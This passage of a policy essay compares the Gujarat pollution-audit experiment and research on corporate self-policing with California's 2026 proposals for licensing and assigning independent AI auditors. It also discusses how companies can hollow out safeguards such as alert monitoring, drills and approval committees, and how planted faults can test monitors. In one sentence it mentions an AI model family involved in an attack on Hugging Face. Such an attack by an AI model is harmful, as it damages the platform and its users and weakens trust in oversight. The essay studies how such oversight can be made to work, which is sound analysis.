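The US Environmental Protection Agency encourages companies to look for their own violations and report them. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) used data on industrial sites covered by the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003 to study when plants that promise to police themselves do so. Plants were more likely to follow through if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and if they had made the promise without an explicit threat of penalties. Plants with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to follow through.

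The Australian survey found that businesses had more compliance procedures after an investigation. This does not necessarily conflict with the finding about threats, because a threatened company may well adopt the procedures and then put little effort into them. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation cannot replace enforcement that deters violations.

In a companion study, described in Government Executive's *Assessing the New Regulatory Regime* (2008), the same researchers found that accidental toxic releases fell at plants that committed to police themselves. The evidence for this was strong at plants with clean records, but there was none at plants with worse records. On average, regulators reduced their scrutiny of plants that made the commitment. If regulators treat AI companies this way, a careless company could get lighter supervision by making a promise it is unlikely to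 keep.

### Repairs for each failed test

How to fix a measure depends on which test it fails. If nothing the measure does could affect the harm, more staff or authority will not help, and the company needs a different measure.

If a team lacks resources, the company can tie the team's size to its workload, much as the Gujarat researchers based the audit fee on the cost of taking readings. In the earlier example, a company with 4,000 alerts a day had 20 reviewers and needed 67. If each costs $150,000 a year (an invented figure), the other 47 would cost about $7 million a year. But the company could also satisfy the rule without hiring anyone, by making its software less sensitive until it raised only 1,200 alerts a day, which 20 people can review properly. To prevent this, someone has to check a sample of the conversations that the software didn't flag.

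An advisory committee can stop a harmful release only if the company must get its approval first. Requiring approval delays every release, including the safe ones, and the committee will sometimes block a release that would have done no harm. The approval becomes a formality if members approve whatever reaches them. To prevent this, the company can make one member responsible for explaining each approval in writing, including which test result would have led to a refusal. If the same explanation would fit every model, the committee has probably stopped examining the models.

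Authority also depends on who chooses the people who hold it, so an outside body can appoint committee members or assign auditors. In Gujarat, the flat fee was 21,000 rupees (about $420) more than plants usually paid. After adding the cost of repeat visits and the plants' spending on cleaner equipment, Duflo and colleagues put the total cost at about $1,300 per plant. They tentatively estimated the benefits at $7,300, but called these figures far from definitive. Independent appointment can become a formality if auditors hope to win other work from the company later. Banning such work for a few years would reduce this risk, but some experts would then refuse to become auditors.

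When a company can withdraw a measure too easily, it can promise to give notice before any amendment. This also delays good changes. A company could get around the promise by announcing every few months that it "may revise" its safeguards, so that a notice is always in force. Each notice should therefore contain the exact new wording and expire if the company does not adopt that wording by a set date.

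Regular drills are the way to fix a measure that fails in operation. Twelve a year, each taking ten people three hours, would use 360 hours of staff time. Drills become a formality if everyone knows the date or the organisers choose easy scenarios. The Gujarat auditors knew how often repeat readings would happen, but not when. A company can likewise commit to a number of drills and let an outsider choose the dates and scenarios. Under California's "kill switch" proposal, an independent organisation would do the regular checking, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026).

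A company can start to record every safety objection and what happened to it. This takes little work, though lawyers may worry that a court will one day demand the record. For the same reason, staff may start raising objections only in conversation, which would leave those objections out of the record and make it useless. An assessor can check for this by comparing the record with what staff say in private interviews.

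### California's plan for auditors

The experts Governor Newsom appointed reported in November 2026. California already had a law, Senate Bill 813, that requires the state to certify independent organisations to test advanced AI models by January 2028, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that a second law creates a state register of AI auditors.

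The experts want to go further and make independent testing compulsory throughout training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Jefferson Public Radio reports that the state would license auditors and could revoke the licences of those who lacked independence or expertise. The experts also recommended that the state consider assigning auditors itself instead of letting companies hire them.

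At a California Senate hearing in October, Rif Saurous of METR described the problem this would address, saying that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies will want to work with them again.

| Gujarat experiment | California's published proposals |
|---|---|
| Random assignment of auditors | Consider having state officials assign evaluations |
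| A flat fee from a central pool | A surcharge on the fees companies pay auditors, to fund public computing |
| Repeat readings, with pay linked to accuracy | Revoking the licences of auditors who lack independence or expertise |
| A regulator that punished the worst plants | State safety standards and the power to order an emergency shutdown |

Licensing on its own is the weakest part of this plan, because Gujarat already had certified auditors and the power to strike them off when nearly a third of readings were falsely reported as legal. State assignment of auditors is closer to what the experiment changed, but the experts only asked the state to consider it. The published proposals also don't mention routine repeat testing, and without it the state would struggle to know whose licence to revoke.

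The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, promised to move quickly to put incident reporting and shutdown powers into law. His published statement did not mention who should choose the auditors.

### What may not carry over to AI

A second team in Gujarat could measure the same pollutant at the same outlet and expect a similar result, but two honest teams testing an AI model may reach different conclusions. Suppose a model has a serious flaw that a competent team finds half the time. If the first team is honest, there is a 25 per cent chance that it misses the flaw and a second team finds it. If the first team never really looks, the chance is 50 per cent. One such disagreement is therefore only weak evidence that the first team did not really look.

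The state could get better evidence by planting faults. Duflo and colleagues cite a similar idea in theoretical work by the economist David Rahman, in which whoever hires a monitor secretly changes what the monitor is checking and sees whether the monitor reports the change. If the state hid five faults in a test copy of a company's monitoring system, a team with an independent 50 per cent chance of finding each fault would have a 97 per cent chance of finding at least one, while a team that never looked would find none. This method works only for faults that somebody has already thought of.

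Auditors are also much scarcer in AI. In Gujarat, more auditors wanted to join the experiment than it had room for, and 42 audit firms were working at the sample plants in the first year. Few organisations can investigate the most advanced AI models, and many of them already work with the companies they would audit. Random assignment does little if every auditor on the list depends on the same few companies for access or future work.

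Costs make that dependence worse. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI supplied for free, according to The Next Web. That sum would have paid for more than 400 audits in Gujarat. The AI agents that did much of the analysis ran on a model from the same family as one involved in the attack. A central pool for AI audits would have to cover computing as well as salaries, or auditors would still need gifts from the companies they investigate.

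Repeat visits are also a weaker check on auditors who have few companies to audit. A Gujarat auditor with 15 plants, each with a 20 per cent chance of a repeat visit, would have about a 96 per cent chance of at least one a year. An auditor who examines one AI company a year would have a 20 per cent chance, and about a one in three chance of going five years without any. The state would therefore have to check a much larger share of AI audits, perhaps all of them. It could do this fairly cheaply for computer records, by giving the same logs to two teams without telling either about the other.

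Assigning auditors at random every year might also waste expertise, since an auditor may need months to understand a company's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in such fields. A three-year term that the company cannot end early or renew would give an auditor time to learn without the prospect of reappointment.

The largest difference is that Gujarat's auditors measured the pollution that the state wanted to reduce and that the regulator had a history of punishing. Auditors of AI companies mostly have to judge whether safeguards would prevent a harm that has not happened yet. Better incentives would make them report more honestly, but they could still rely on a test that misses the danger. California could begin with questions that have a clear answer, such as whether every training run has an automatic stop and whether it works within a set time. It could assign those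 audits at random and repeat some of them without warning, while researchers work on better tests for the rest.
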